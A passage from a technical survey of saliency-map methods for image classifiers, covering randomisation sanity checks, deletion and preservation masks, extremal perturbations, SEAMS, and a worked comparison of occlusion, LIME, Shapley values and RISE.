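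Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation. Three of the four similarity measures stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so even random derivatives leave an outline of the photograph, as Smilkov and colleagues had warned. The methods therefore pass when the comparison includes the signs of the attributions, but look much worse when it ignores them.

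The second test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training images right. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

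The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate pieces. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of each digit as evidence for the class. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily have accepted it, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an edge detector, which needs no training, closely resembles guided backpropagation maps. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as they did for the full photograph.

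They found one source of such edges in a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a flat area all nine are in the same state, so the derivative is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the derivative, which means that even the plain gradient traces edges in this network. This may help explain the edge-like maps that Clark and colleagues found.

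### Did the choice of task decide the result?

The weight test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is doubtful for the images Adebayo and colleagues used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Many photographs used to train classifiers have a similar problem, since they show one centred object that matches the label.

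Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers test it on. To separate the two effects, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out:

- For the first task they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
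- For the second they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy.
- The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from one group of five classes determined the label, and the network reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three tasks. The random network's map covered both the espresso and baboon photographs, while the trained network's map concentrated on the espresso. In the second task, the maps highlighted either the shape or the digit, depending on which one the network had learned to name.

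The evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores over many images, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' account. A network that learns to ignore baboons may filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would then leave them out of its partial copy of the image. The examples do not show that the map would change if the same network favoured a different class for the same image.

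Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate the existing methods. The outcome can also depend on the network, so a verdict on the method alone is incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one explanation method to several detectors (programs that draw a box around each object) and singled out one detector for failing.

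### Noise scores well

The cascading test has a different weakness if people use its similarity scores to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uninformative noise gets close to the best possible score. Part of the SSIM for two matching patches A and B is

(2 × covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

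where c is a small constant. Covariance measures how far the two patches vary together. If maps before and after randomisation do not tend to vary in opposite directions, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that draws a fresh random number for every pixel achieves exactly that, without examining the network. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference.

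Gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, so the plain gradient's low similarity after randomisation may come partly from its speckle. The test cannot separate this effect from a real response to the weights.

Binder and colleagues also examined how much of a network stays intact when randomisation starts from the top. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, no set of weights above them can make the class score depend on it. In VGG-16 they randomised everything above layer 12 and compared LRP maps from before and after. A lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the details of a face and hat stayed prominent. A faithful method's maps should remain this similar after randomisation, and adding noise to them would improve the method's score on the randomisation test.

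Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a random unit receives two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. Binder and colleagues proved that the weak group's total contribution then has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding a positive contribution from the strong group. The regions that produced the strong activations will usually still dominate the output, even though the output has changed.

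ResNet-34 has many skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Randomising the weights of a single layer left the network's 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their earlier values. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network was still giving similar outputs.

Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by occlusion, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients, although all three had beaten it on the randomisation test.

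Zimmermann and Loho (2026) reported similar results in *Hidden Monotonicity*. They measured how far the logit fell as they removed the top-ranked 20% of pixels. On ResNet-18, guided backpropagation scored highest of the methods they listed, at 1.757, against 1.226 for Integrated Gradients and 1.067 for a random ranking. On VGG-16 it was among the stronger methods but not the best.

The occlusion results are weaker evidence than they seem. On photographs with one centred object, a map that outlines the object would probably do well whichever class it was meant to explain. Blurring patches also makes the image somewhat unlike the training data, and for this reason Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

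### Maps that stay similar by one measure

Perturbation methods record the classifier's response to each change, so we might expect them to pass this test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that the maps from its masking methods grew less similar as more layers were randomised. But a 2026 result shows that the test's outcome can depend on the measure used.

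Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, completely randomised small medical image classifiers and compared the maps before and after on 28 images. For RISE, a perturbation method that covers the image with random masks, the two maps had a rank correlation of −0.076, and their top 10% of locations overlapped by 0.096, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was still 0.999, where 1 means the same up to scale.

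Cosine similarity is misleading here because RISE maps are smooth and have no negative values. For example, two maps with only two locations, (10, 11) and (11, 10), have a cosine similarity of 0.995 because both consist mostly of the same large constant, but they rank the locations in opposite orders. Angelakis therefore warns against interpreting the cosine alone.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Integrated Gradients had the lowest cosine similarity in the same experiment, at 0.628, so it appears far more sensitive to the weights than RISE by that measure. It appears less sensitive than RISE when measured by the overlap between the top 10% of locations, which was 0.225, more than twice the figure for RISE.

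Randomisation can also change the calculation behind a map more than the map itself. *Playing the Network Backward* represents gradients and LRP as distributions over routes from the output back to the input, and measures how far these distributions change. In the cascading test, they changed from the first randomised layer onwards and levelled off near the value for fully random networks. The maps changed less. For one version of LRP on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the maps' absolute values still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with those of the original maps after full randomisation.

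A method can therefore use the weights throughout its calculation and still lose most of the difference between the trained and randomised networks when it reduces the result to one number per pixel. This explains why the map fails the randomisation test, but the failure still matters because the map is what the user sees. *Playing the Network Backward* also does not dispute that the map fails.

### What failing and passing justify

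Failing a randomisation test is strong evidence against using a map to find out what a particular classifier has learned, provided that two conditions hold. The randomisation must have changed the classifier's behaviour, which researchers can check by comparing its outputs. There must also be some reason to expect a different map, a condition that the single digit on a blank background does not meet. When both conditions hold, the map cannot help a developer tell a trained classifier from a broken one. The method will not necessarily fail on every classifier, as the espresso and baboon task demonstrates.

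Some of the evidence against guided backpropagation does not depend on randomisation, so the objections to randomisation do not apply to it. In the panda experiment, the network kept its trained weights and changed its answer, but the map stayed almost the same. The comparison of maps for different classes also used a trained network, VGG-16. Guided backpropagation may be a reasonable guide to which parts of an image get through a network's filters, which would fit its good occlusion results, but it is a poor guide to why the network chose one class over another.

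Passing a randomisation test justifies much less than failing one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because a map can pass the test without explaining anything about the classifier. For example, someone could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and publish the resulting speckle as a saliency map. The speckle would be the same each time for a given network and different for every set of weights, so it would pass the test.

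## The deletion mask of 2017 and explanation as prediction

Fong and Vedaldi criticised earlier saliency maps and proposed a definition of explanation that lets anyone check an explanation by experiment. They started from two questions about a trained classifier, which are what properties the function from images to scores has (the "what" question) and which internal mechanism gives it those properties (the "how" question). Their paper concentrates on the "what" question. Vedaldi later added the question of how a network learns what it does, in his tutorial slides *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution* (2019). He listed spurious correlations under "what" and spatial reasoning under "how".

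### Explanations as rules

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts a classifier's response to certain inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 when it detects a robin and −1 otherwise. One rule for it is "the output is +1 exactly when the image shows a robin". The rule's error is how often it predicts the wrong output on images drawn from a stated source. They measure faithfulness by the expected value of this error, so a lower error means a more faithful explanation.

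A rule's measured error depends on which images are used. If the classifier outputs +1 for only one image in a hundred, the rule "the output is always −1" has an error of 1%, even though it is useless for identifying robins. The robin rule has a different weakness. Its error is the classifier's own error rate, so people learn something new from it only if they did not know what the classifier was trained for.

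The second example is the rule that the classifier gives the same output for two images if one is a rotated copy of the other. The error has to be an average over rotated pairs only, because two photographs drawn independently are practically never rotations of each other, and the rule would hold trivially over all pairs. A graded version limits the rotation to an angle θ. At θ = 0 the rule is always true and uninformative, so the most informative version uses the largest θ at which the rule still holds well enough.

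A computer can search for such rules in the same way that it trains a classifier. It picks the rule Q that minimises

λ × R(Q) + average error of Q on n sample images

where R(Q) is a penalty that is larger for complicated or uninformative rules, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the errors.

This standard concerns only the classifier's behaviour. If two networks compute the same function in different ways, the same rules are true of both, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

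### The deletion game and the preservation game

A saliency map concerns one photograph, so it needs a local rule that predicts the classifier's response to altered versions of that photograph. The gradient is such a rule, but as the linear-classifier objection showed, it covers small changes of every kind, including ones that add things to the image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation's meaning depends largely on what the changes to the input mean. To find out which regions the classifier uses, it is natural to delete regions.

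A mask m does the deleting. It assigns each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Nobody can know what the camera would have recorded without the object, so they tried three substitutes. If x₀(u) is the original value of pixel u, the altered value is

- constant: m(u) × x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) × μ₀, where μ₀ is an average colour
- noise: m(u) × x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) × η(u), where η(u) is a random number drawn for that pixel
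- blur: a weighted average of the pixels around u, over a width of σ₀ × (1 − m(u)), where σ₀ = 10 pixels gives a heavy blur

(The 2017 paper prints the blur width as σ₀ × m(u), which would blur the pixels the mask is meant to keep. The 2019 follow-up has 1 − m(u).)

Φ(x₀; m) stands for the altered photograph and f_c for the classifier's score for class c. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse, by choosing the mask that minimises

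λ × sum over u of (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The sum measures how much of the photograph has gone, and λ is the price of each deleted pixel. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, by minimising

λ × sum over u of m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The two games can have different answers. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat whenever at least one ear is visible. Preservation needs to keep only one ear, whichever it is, while deletion has to remove both. If the classifier needs both ears, preservation has to keep both and deletion needs to remove only one. Neither answer is wrong, but a reader has to know which game highlighted a single ear to interpret the result.

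Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use a photograph of seals to show the difference between what they call the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. The sufficient region was tiny and contained part of one seal's face, with its whiskers. Even a person would have found it hard to recognise, but the classifier was more than 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove all the evidence for seals.

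To solve either game, the computer starts with a mask, then repeatedly runs the altered photograph through the network, backpropagates from the score to the mask, and adjusts the mask slightly. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps. They present this as an extension of gradient saliency that uses many gradients instead of one.

### Masks that fool the network

The first version of the deletion game often found masks that deleted nothing recognisable. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, gave one picture of a cup a probability of 0.9964 for "espresso". A mask that added faint swirls along the rim of the cup reduced this to 0.0000. For a picture of a maypole, the probability fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000, but the mask left the pole standing and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. These masks work because a small, carefully designed change to an image can completely change a neural network's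 output, a known weakness. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise was more vulnerable to this than blurring them, because it makes sharp contrasts easier to create.

The swirls are valid under the definition of explanation as prediction, because the mask correctly predicts that this change will sharply lower the score. Fong and Vedaldi agree that such artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour, but they wanted to describe its behaviour in normal use, where it would almost never receive such an image. The rule therefore had to hold over a narrower set of inputs, and they made three changes to the method to enforce this restriction.

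They shifted the photograph by a few random pixels at each step, so that a mask could not depend on exact alignment. They stored the mask as a coarse grid of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it eightfold with smoothing, which rules out fine patterns. They also added a penalty on differences between neighbouring cells. The final objective is to minimise

λ₁ × sum of (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ × sum of |∇m(u)|^β + average over τ of f_c(Φ(x₀ shifted by τ; M))

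Here u runs over the cells of the coarse mask m, and M is the enlarged mask applied to the photograph. The term ∇m(u) is the difference between cell u and its neighbours, and τ is the random shift, from 0 to 3 pixels. The usual settings were λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. With β = 3, a jump of 0.5 between neighbouring cells counts as 0.125 and a jump of 0.1 counts as 0.001, so the penalty falls mainly on sharp edges. The score f_c was the class probability, and deletion was done by blurring. The search began from the smallest central disc whose removal cut the score by 99% relative to blurring the whole photograph.

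### What the masks found

In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon on the plate rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring one boxed region at a time. Blurring the jar lowered the probability of the label from 0.610 to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suggest that the training pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. The test shows that the probability depends on the region containing the spoon, but their explanation of how the network came to depend on it is only a sensible guess.

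They used the same check to compare maps. For a pickup truck, a rival method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, highlighted the back bumper, while the mask covered the upper half of the truck. Blurring a box chosen from the mask lowered the probability of "pickup" from 0.717 to 0.018, but blurring the bumper raised it to 0.850. A gradient map on its own can't be shown wrong in this way. The rise after blurring the bumper doesn't necessarily mean that the bumper counted against "pickup", since a probability also rises when the logits of competing classes fall.

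A larger experiment tested which method could suppress the classifier's score with the smallest box. For each saliency map, the researchers kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them, blurred the image inside it and recorded the score. They repeated this at eleven thresholds and looked for the smallest box that achieved a given suppression. On average, the masks gave smaller boxes than the six other methods at suppression levels of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The comparison favours the mask, because the search had already optimised it against the same kind of classifier and the same blur.

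In a more independent test on 5,000 photographs, the masks were smoothed further, cut off at various thresholds to give plain keep-or-delete regions, and applied with constant colour and noise as well as blur. The classifier's score fell quickly with all three. A mask that depended on a delicate pattern would probably not have lowered the score after these changes, so the test is good evidence that the final masks mostly avoid the artefacts.

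They also used the masks to test a hunch that animals' faces matter more to the classifier than their feet. They took 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5 × 5 pixel window around each mark. In all 76 classes the mask deleted the eyes more than the feet. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Some of the difference could come from the method, since the search starts from a disc in the centre and feet tend to be near the edge of a picture.

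When an attacker had altered an image to fool the classifier, the mask looked abnormal, and a second network trained on the masks could tell altered images from clean ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to an altered image restored the classifier's original answer in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

The results were modest on two tests that compare maps with the positions of objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on an object of the right class. In localisation, a box drawn from the map must overlap enough with a hand-drawn box. The table gives each method's best localisation result over three ways of choosing the threshold.

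| Method | Pointing hits (%) | Localisation errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion mask | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 51.0 | 57.0 |

Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do especially well, because the deletion game looks for a minimal part or a spurious correlation, not the whole object. The earlier objection to hand-drawn outlines also applies. Fong makes this point in her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), about a classifier that recognises dumbbells by the arms holding them.

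These are fair reasons to discount the tests, but they don't explain the whole shortfall. The masks also failed on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness penalties. Simply sliding a blurred disc over the photograph and noting where the classifier's score fell most gave 45.4% in the pointing game, well above the mask's result.

### How much a mask establishes

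Fong later defended the masks as falsifiable, because anyone can apply the mask to the photograph and see whether the score falls. The truck example supports her. But passing this check confirms only one prediction about one altered photograph, whereas the definition requires an expected error over a stated set of inputs. None of the mask experiments reports such an error. The test with 5,000 photographs comes closest, since it uses altered versions that the search had not tried.

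Finding masks by following gradients is consistent with criticising gradient maps, because the gradient proposes changes to the mask and an ordinary run of the classifier then measures their effect. If the gradient misleads the search, the score visibly fails to fall. The search cannot guarantee the smallest possible mask, because gradient descent can settle on a mask that no small adjustment improves even when a smaller, quite different one exists.

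The penalties are a more serious difficulty. With λ₁ = 0.0001, and ignoring smoothness, deleting one more cell improves the objective if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. Nothing about the classifier determines that threshold. For the localisation and pointing tests, Fong and Vedaldi used a λ₁ ten times as large and a β of 2, and suppressed the top five classes together instead of one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi conceded in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) that the trade-off had no clear meaning. The score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, so different settings give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them.

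The starting point of the search also affects the resulting map. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, started the search from different random masks and also varied the blur radius and the number of steps. The maps were more consistent for classifiers trained to be robust than for ordinary ones, so some of the instability comes from the classifier, not just the search.

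Even with a perfect search, several masks may be equally good, as with the cat that has two ears. A single published mask shows only one of them, so someone who sees the left ear highlighted could wrongly conclude that the right ear doesn't matter. Fong and Vedaldi invite a similar confusion when they call the spoon and the truck's upper half "minimally sufficient parts". They found these parts with the deletion game, which shows that the score collapses without them. The preservation game would test whether the spoon alone keeps the score high.

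A mask also doesn't answer the "how" question. The network might have an internal unit that responds to spoons and feeds the "chocolate sauce" logit, or it might respond to shiny curves next to something brown. The blurred boxes are compatible with both. This isn't a flaw in a method designed to answer the "what" question, but a developer who wants to repair the network may need to know which mechanism it uses.

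### Training a network to draw masks

Dabkowski and Gal, who worked on the problem at the same time, thought it was a mistake to search for a mask separately for each photograph. The search is slow, and they argued that it overfits the mask to that photograph instead of capturing the classifier's general behaviour. They also pointed out that every way of removing evidence introduces new evidence. For example, painting a region green may suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe".

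They combined the two games in one objective. For a photograph X and a mask M, it is to minimise

λ₁ × TV(M) + λ₂ × AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ × f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV(M) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV(M) is the mask's average, so the first two terms favour smooth, small regions. The third term is low if the classifier still recognises the class from the region alone, and the fourth is low if it no longer recognises the class once the region is removed. The constants λ₁ to λ₃ weight the terms, and λ₄, which the paper sets to 0.3, keeps a substantial penalty on the remaining probability even when that probability is small. If the classifier needs only one ear to recognise a cat, this objective favours marking both ears, which is arguably more informative.

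They then trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to produce masks that score well on this objective. This network can process over 100 photographs a second. During training, they replaced the deleted parts half the time with a blurred copy and otherwise with a random colour plus noise, so that the masking network could not adapt to one kind of replacement. In 30% of cases they asked for a class that was not in the picture and rewarded an empty mask. Without these cases, the network ignored the requested class and outlined the most prominent object.

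The weakness of this approach is that the masking network takes the photograph itself as input and starts from layers already trained to recognise objects, so it could learn where objects usually are instead of what this classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal report a localisation error of 36.9% for GoogLeNet, against 43.1% for the deletion mask, but a network that had merely learned to outline objects would also do well on that test. They acknowledge that their model may have biases of its own. In a smaller experiment they trained a masking network from scratch and still got recognisable outlines, so the pre-trained layers are not essential, but that network could also have merely learned to outline objects. Fong adds that a trained masking network may fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on, which is where a developer may most need an explanation.

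### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues kept the separate search for each photograph and removed the price on area. Their method fixes the area in advance, for example at 10% of the photograph, and asks which region of that size keeps the score highest:

m_a = the mask with area a, among sufficiently smooth masks, that maximises f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

They repeat the search for several areas and choose a target score, usually the score of the untouched photograph. They then find the smallest area whose best mask reaches the target, and call that mask an extremal perturbation.

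Calling a mask "extremal" is a stronger claim than the 2017 mask could support. If the search has worked, this region reaches the target and no smaller region does. One mask can then be used to predict the results for a family of altered photographs, which is closer to the original idea of a rule.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values and penalizes their squared difference from an ideal list. For a mask of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros followed by two ones. The penalty's weight is so large that it forces the mask to match the list, and the exact weight then has little influence. To make the mask smooth, the method spreads each mask value over its surroundings with a fixed kernel and takes the maximum wherever the spread values overlap. Plain averaging would have left the mask grey in places where it should be close to 0 or 1.

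For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. In 98.45% of the validation photographs, the score rose steadily with the permitted area until it reached the target. In the pointing game, the method scored 88.0% on one collection of photographs against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM was ahead on three of the four combinations of network and photographs. The masks also changed markedly in the examples where the network's weights were randomised from the top down.

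Fong and colleagues describe the method as free of tunable settings in the optimisation, but someone still has to choose the target score, the kernel and the strength of the blur. The claim that no smaller region would be enough also depends on the search having found the best mask at each area. They tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%. Two different regions of the same size can still do equally well.

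They also began to address the "how" question by applying masks to the channels inside a network, where a channel is the grid of outputs of one filter. In a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, they searched for the smallest set that kept the class logit at its original value. In one example, that set had 25 channels. They then generated pictures that strongly excited the selected channels to see what those channels responded to. This locates part of the computation, but it doesn't explain how the later layers combine the channels.

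### SEAMS and the pixels that are enough

A recent version of the preservation game is SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* It can preserve any output of a network, such as a class probability or the internal summary the network makes of the whole picture. If g is the chosen output, SEAMS minimises

average squared difference between g(altered photograph) and g(original) + 2 × α

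where α is a budget that limits the average value of the mask. The search adjusts the budget along with the mask. If one region gets more of the budget the others get less, and this competition drives most mask values close to 0 or 1. SEAMS fills the deleted areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same photograph, rotated, swirled and recoloured. It also shifts, crops and recolours the result at random during the search, which serves the same purpose as the jitter of 2017.

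In a photograph of a sundae, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for ice cream highlighted the white scoop, and the mask for chocolate sauce highlighted the brown drizzle. In pictures with many similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to keep one or a few and drop the rest. As Trędowicz and colleagues note, this is a correct consequence of asking what is sufficient. A strawberry that is dark in the map may therefore affect the classification as much as a bright one.

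In their measurements on a larger transformer, SEAMS did better than LeGrad, a rival method, at preserving the class probability but worse at reducing it through deletion. Keeping only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filling in the rest from their surroundings retained an average class probability of 74.2% with SEAMS and 26.0% with LeGrad. Removing the top-ranked pixels first lowered the probability, averaged over the course of the removal, to 39.7% with SEAMS and 23.2% with LeGrad.

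Whether the preserved pixels are enough also depends on what fills the rest of the image. On ten photographs, the average class probability was 0.934 when the rest was a blurred copy of the photograph and 0.682 when it was plain grey. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 1.000 with blur and 0.261 with grey. The blurred surroundings evidently supplied some of the evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore say that a mask is sufficient only together with its filling, and this qualification applies to every preservation mask.

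As a randomisation check, they also replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, repeated the search on 100 photographs and compared the new masks with the originals. The correlation was 0.278, and the overlap, meaning the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.042. Small masks rarely overlap by chance and the search is partly random, so these numbers have to be compared with a baseline. In another of their experiments, masks for the same trained network from different random starts had an overlap of about 0.6 and a correlation of about 0.84, so randomness in the search cannot explain the drop.

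The check is still easier to pass than it looks. A random network's output may hardly depend on the photograph. Almost any mask would then preserve the output, and the search would return an arbitrary mask. Repeating the search on the same random network from different starting points would show whether this happened.

The correlation of 0.278 is also slightly higher than the 0.266 that Trędowicz and colleagues found between the masks for two properly trained networks, a transformer and a convolutional network. The overlap between those two masks was 0.127. The researchers conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence, because the masks differ far more between networks than between random starts.

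Their own transfer experiment makes this doubtful. Given only the top 10% of pixels, the transformer retained 58.8% of its class probability with its own masks and 60.3% with the convolutional network's. The convolutional network did better with its own masks, retaining 67.7% against 53.6% with the transformer's. With a random scatter of pixels, the transformer retained 51.6% and the convolutional network 43.9%, because the filling can rebuild much of a picture from evenly scattered points. Since the transformer did about as well with either network's masks, it may be able to use either set of evidence, with the search happening to find one of them. In that case, two different masks are not enough to establish that two networks rely on different evidence in a picture.

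## Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and random masks compared

The deletion and preservation games each produce a single region. Other perturbation methods give every part of the photograph a number, and the best known are occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE. All four hide parts of the input and record the score, but they combine the scores differently.

The same notation describes all four methods. D is the full set of features, where a feature may be a pixel, a patch or a larger segment. For any subset S of D, u(S) is the classifier score when a baseline replaces the features outside S.

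### Four procedures

**Occlusion** hides one feature at a time:

occlusion value of i = u(D) − u(D without i)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs to find out whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in a late layer was to the lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The feature that most excites an internal unit may therefore not be the one the classification depends on most.

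Occlusion runs the classifier once on the original image and once for each position of the square. Petsiuk and colleagues used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, that makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many features at once. It divides the photograph into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random selections of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. With a constant term a₀, the fit minimises

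sum over sampled S of π(S) × (u(S) − a₀ − sum of aᵢ for i in S)²

The weight π(S) is larger for altered images that are closer to the original, and aᵢ is the importance of superpixel i. LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a non-zero aᵢ, to keep the explanation short. The user chooses the number of samples. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing example.

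Ribeiro and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the linear model predicts the classifier's scores near the original input, which is close to the definition Fong and Vedaldi gave a year later. A user can therefore check the error of the fit before trusting the map. They also admitted that hiding superpixels cannot explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tint.

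In one text example, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier could therefore have used the word as a shortcut, which makes LIME's explanation credible.

**Shapley values** come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP framework on it. Start from the baseline, restore the features one by one in some order, and note how much the score changes when feature i arrives. Then

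Shapley value of i = average of that change over all possible orders

The Shapley values add up to u(D) minus the score with everything hidden, which is the completeness property. Features that always have the same effect get the same value, and a feature that never has any effect gets zero. Calculating the values exactly requires scoring every subset of features, which takes 2^d runs for d features, or 1,048,576 runs for 20 superpixels.

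A common shortcut, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and uses LIME's fit with a particular weight. If S keeps s of the d features, the weight is

π(S) = (d − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (d − s))

The weight is infinite when S is empty or complete, so the fit has to match the score exactly in those two cases.

**RISE** averages scores instead of comparing them:

RISE value of i = average of u(S) over random subsets S that contain i

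Petsiuk and colleagues drew random 7 × 7 grids in which each cell had a 50% chance of being kept, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifted them at random. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another standard classifier. For one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow", and the RISE map for that class highlighted the one black sheep.

### Two classifiers with two features

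The cat classifiers from the deletion and preservation games are small enough to work through by hand. The two features are the left ear and the right ear, both visible in the photograph. The OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one ear is visible, the AND classifier outputs 1 only if both are, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Replacing a feature with its baseline hides that ear.

| Method | OR | AND |
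|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, all subsets weighted equally | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| RISE, half the features kept | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Smallest deletion | both ears | either ear |
| Smallest preservation | either ear | both ears |

For OR, occlusion gives each ear zero, even though the score depends only on the ears. The zeros are correct, because the score stays at 1 when one ear is hidden and the other is visible. They would mislead only someone who took them to mean that the classifier ignores ears.

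A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. Under OR, the first ear added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, while under AND the first adds nothing and the second raises it by 1. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so its value is 0.5 in both cases. More samples or a better approximation would not distinguish the two classifiers, because any method that gives interchangeable features equal values, and whose values add up to the total change in the score, must give (0.5, 0.5) for both.

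The equally weighted LIME fit is 0.25 + 0.5 × left + 0.5 × right for OR and −0.25 + 0.5 × left + 0.5 × right for AND. The two fits differ only in the constant, which a saliency map doesn't show.

LIME normally gives more weight to images close to the original, which changes the result. Suppose the weight is 1 with both ears visible, ½ with one and ¼ with none. The fit then gives each ear 1/3 for OR and 2/3 for AND. If the weight of the image with no ears shrinks to zero, the values become those of occlusion. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves that, without a penalty on complexity, LIME's fit can produce occlusion values, Shapley values or Banzhaf values (the average effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the others), depending only on the weights. Readers of a LIME map therefore need the weights to know which of these quantities it approximates.

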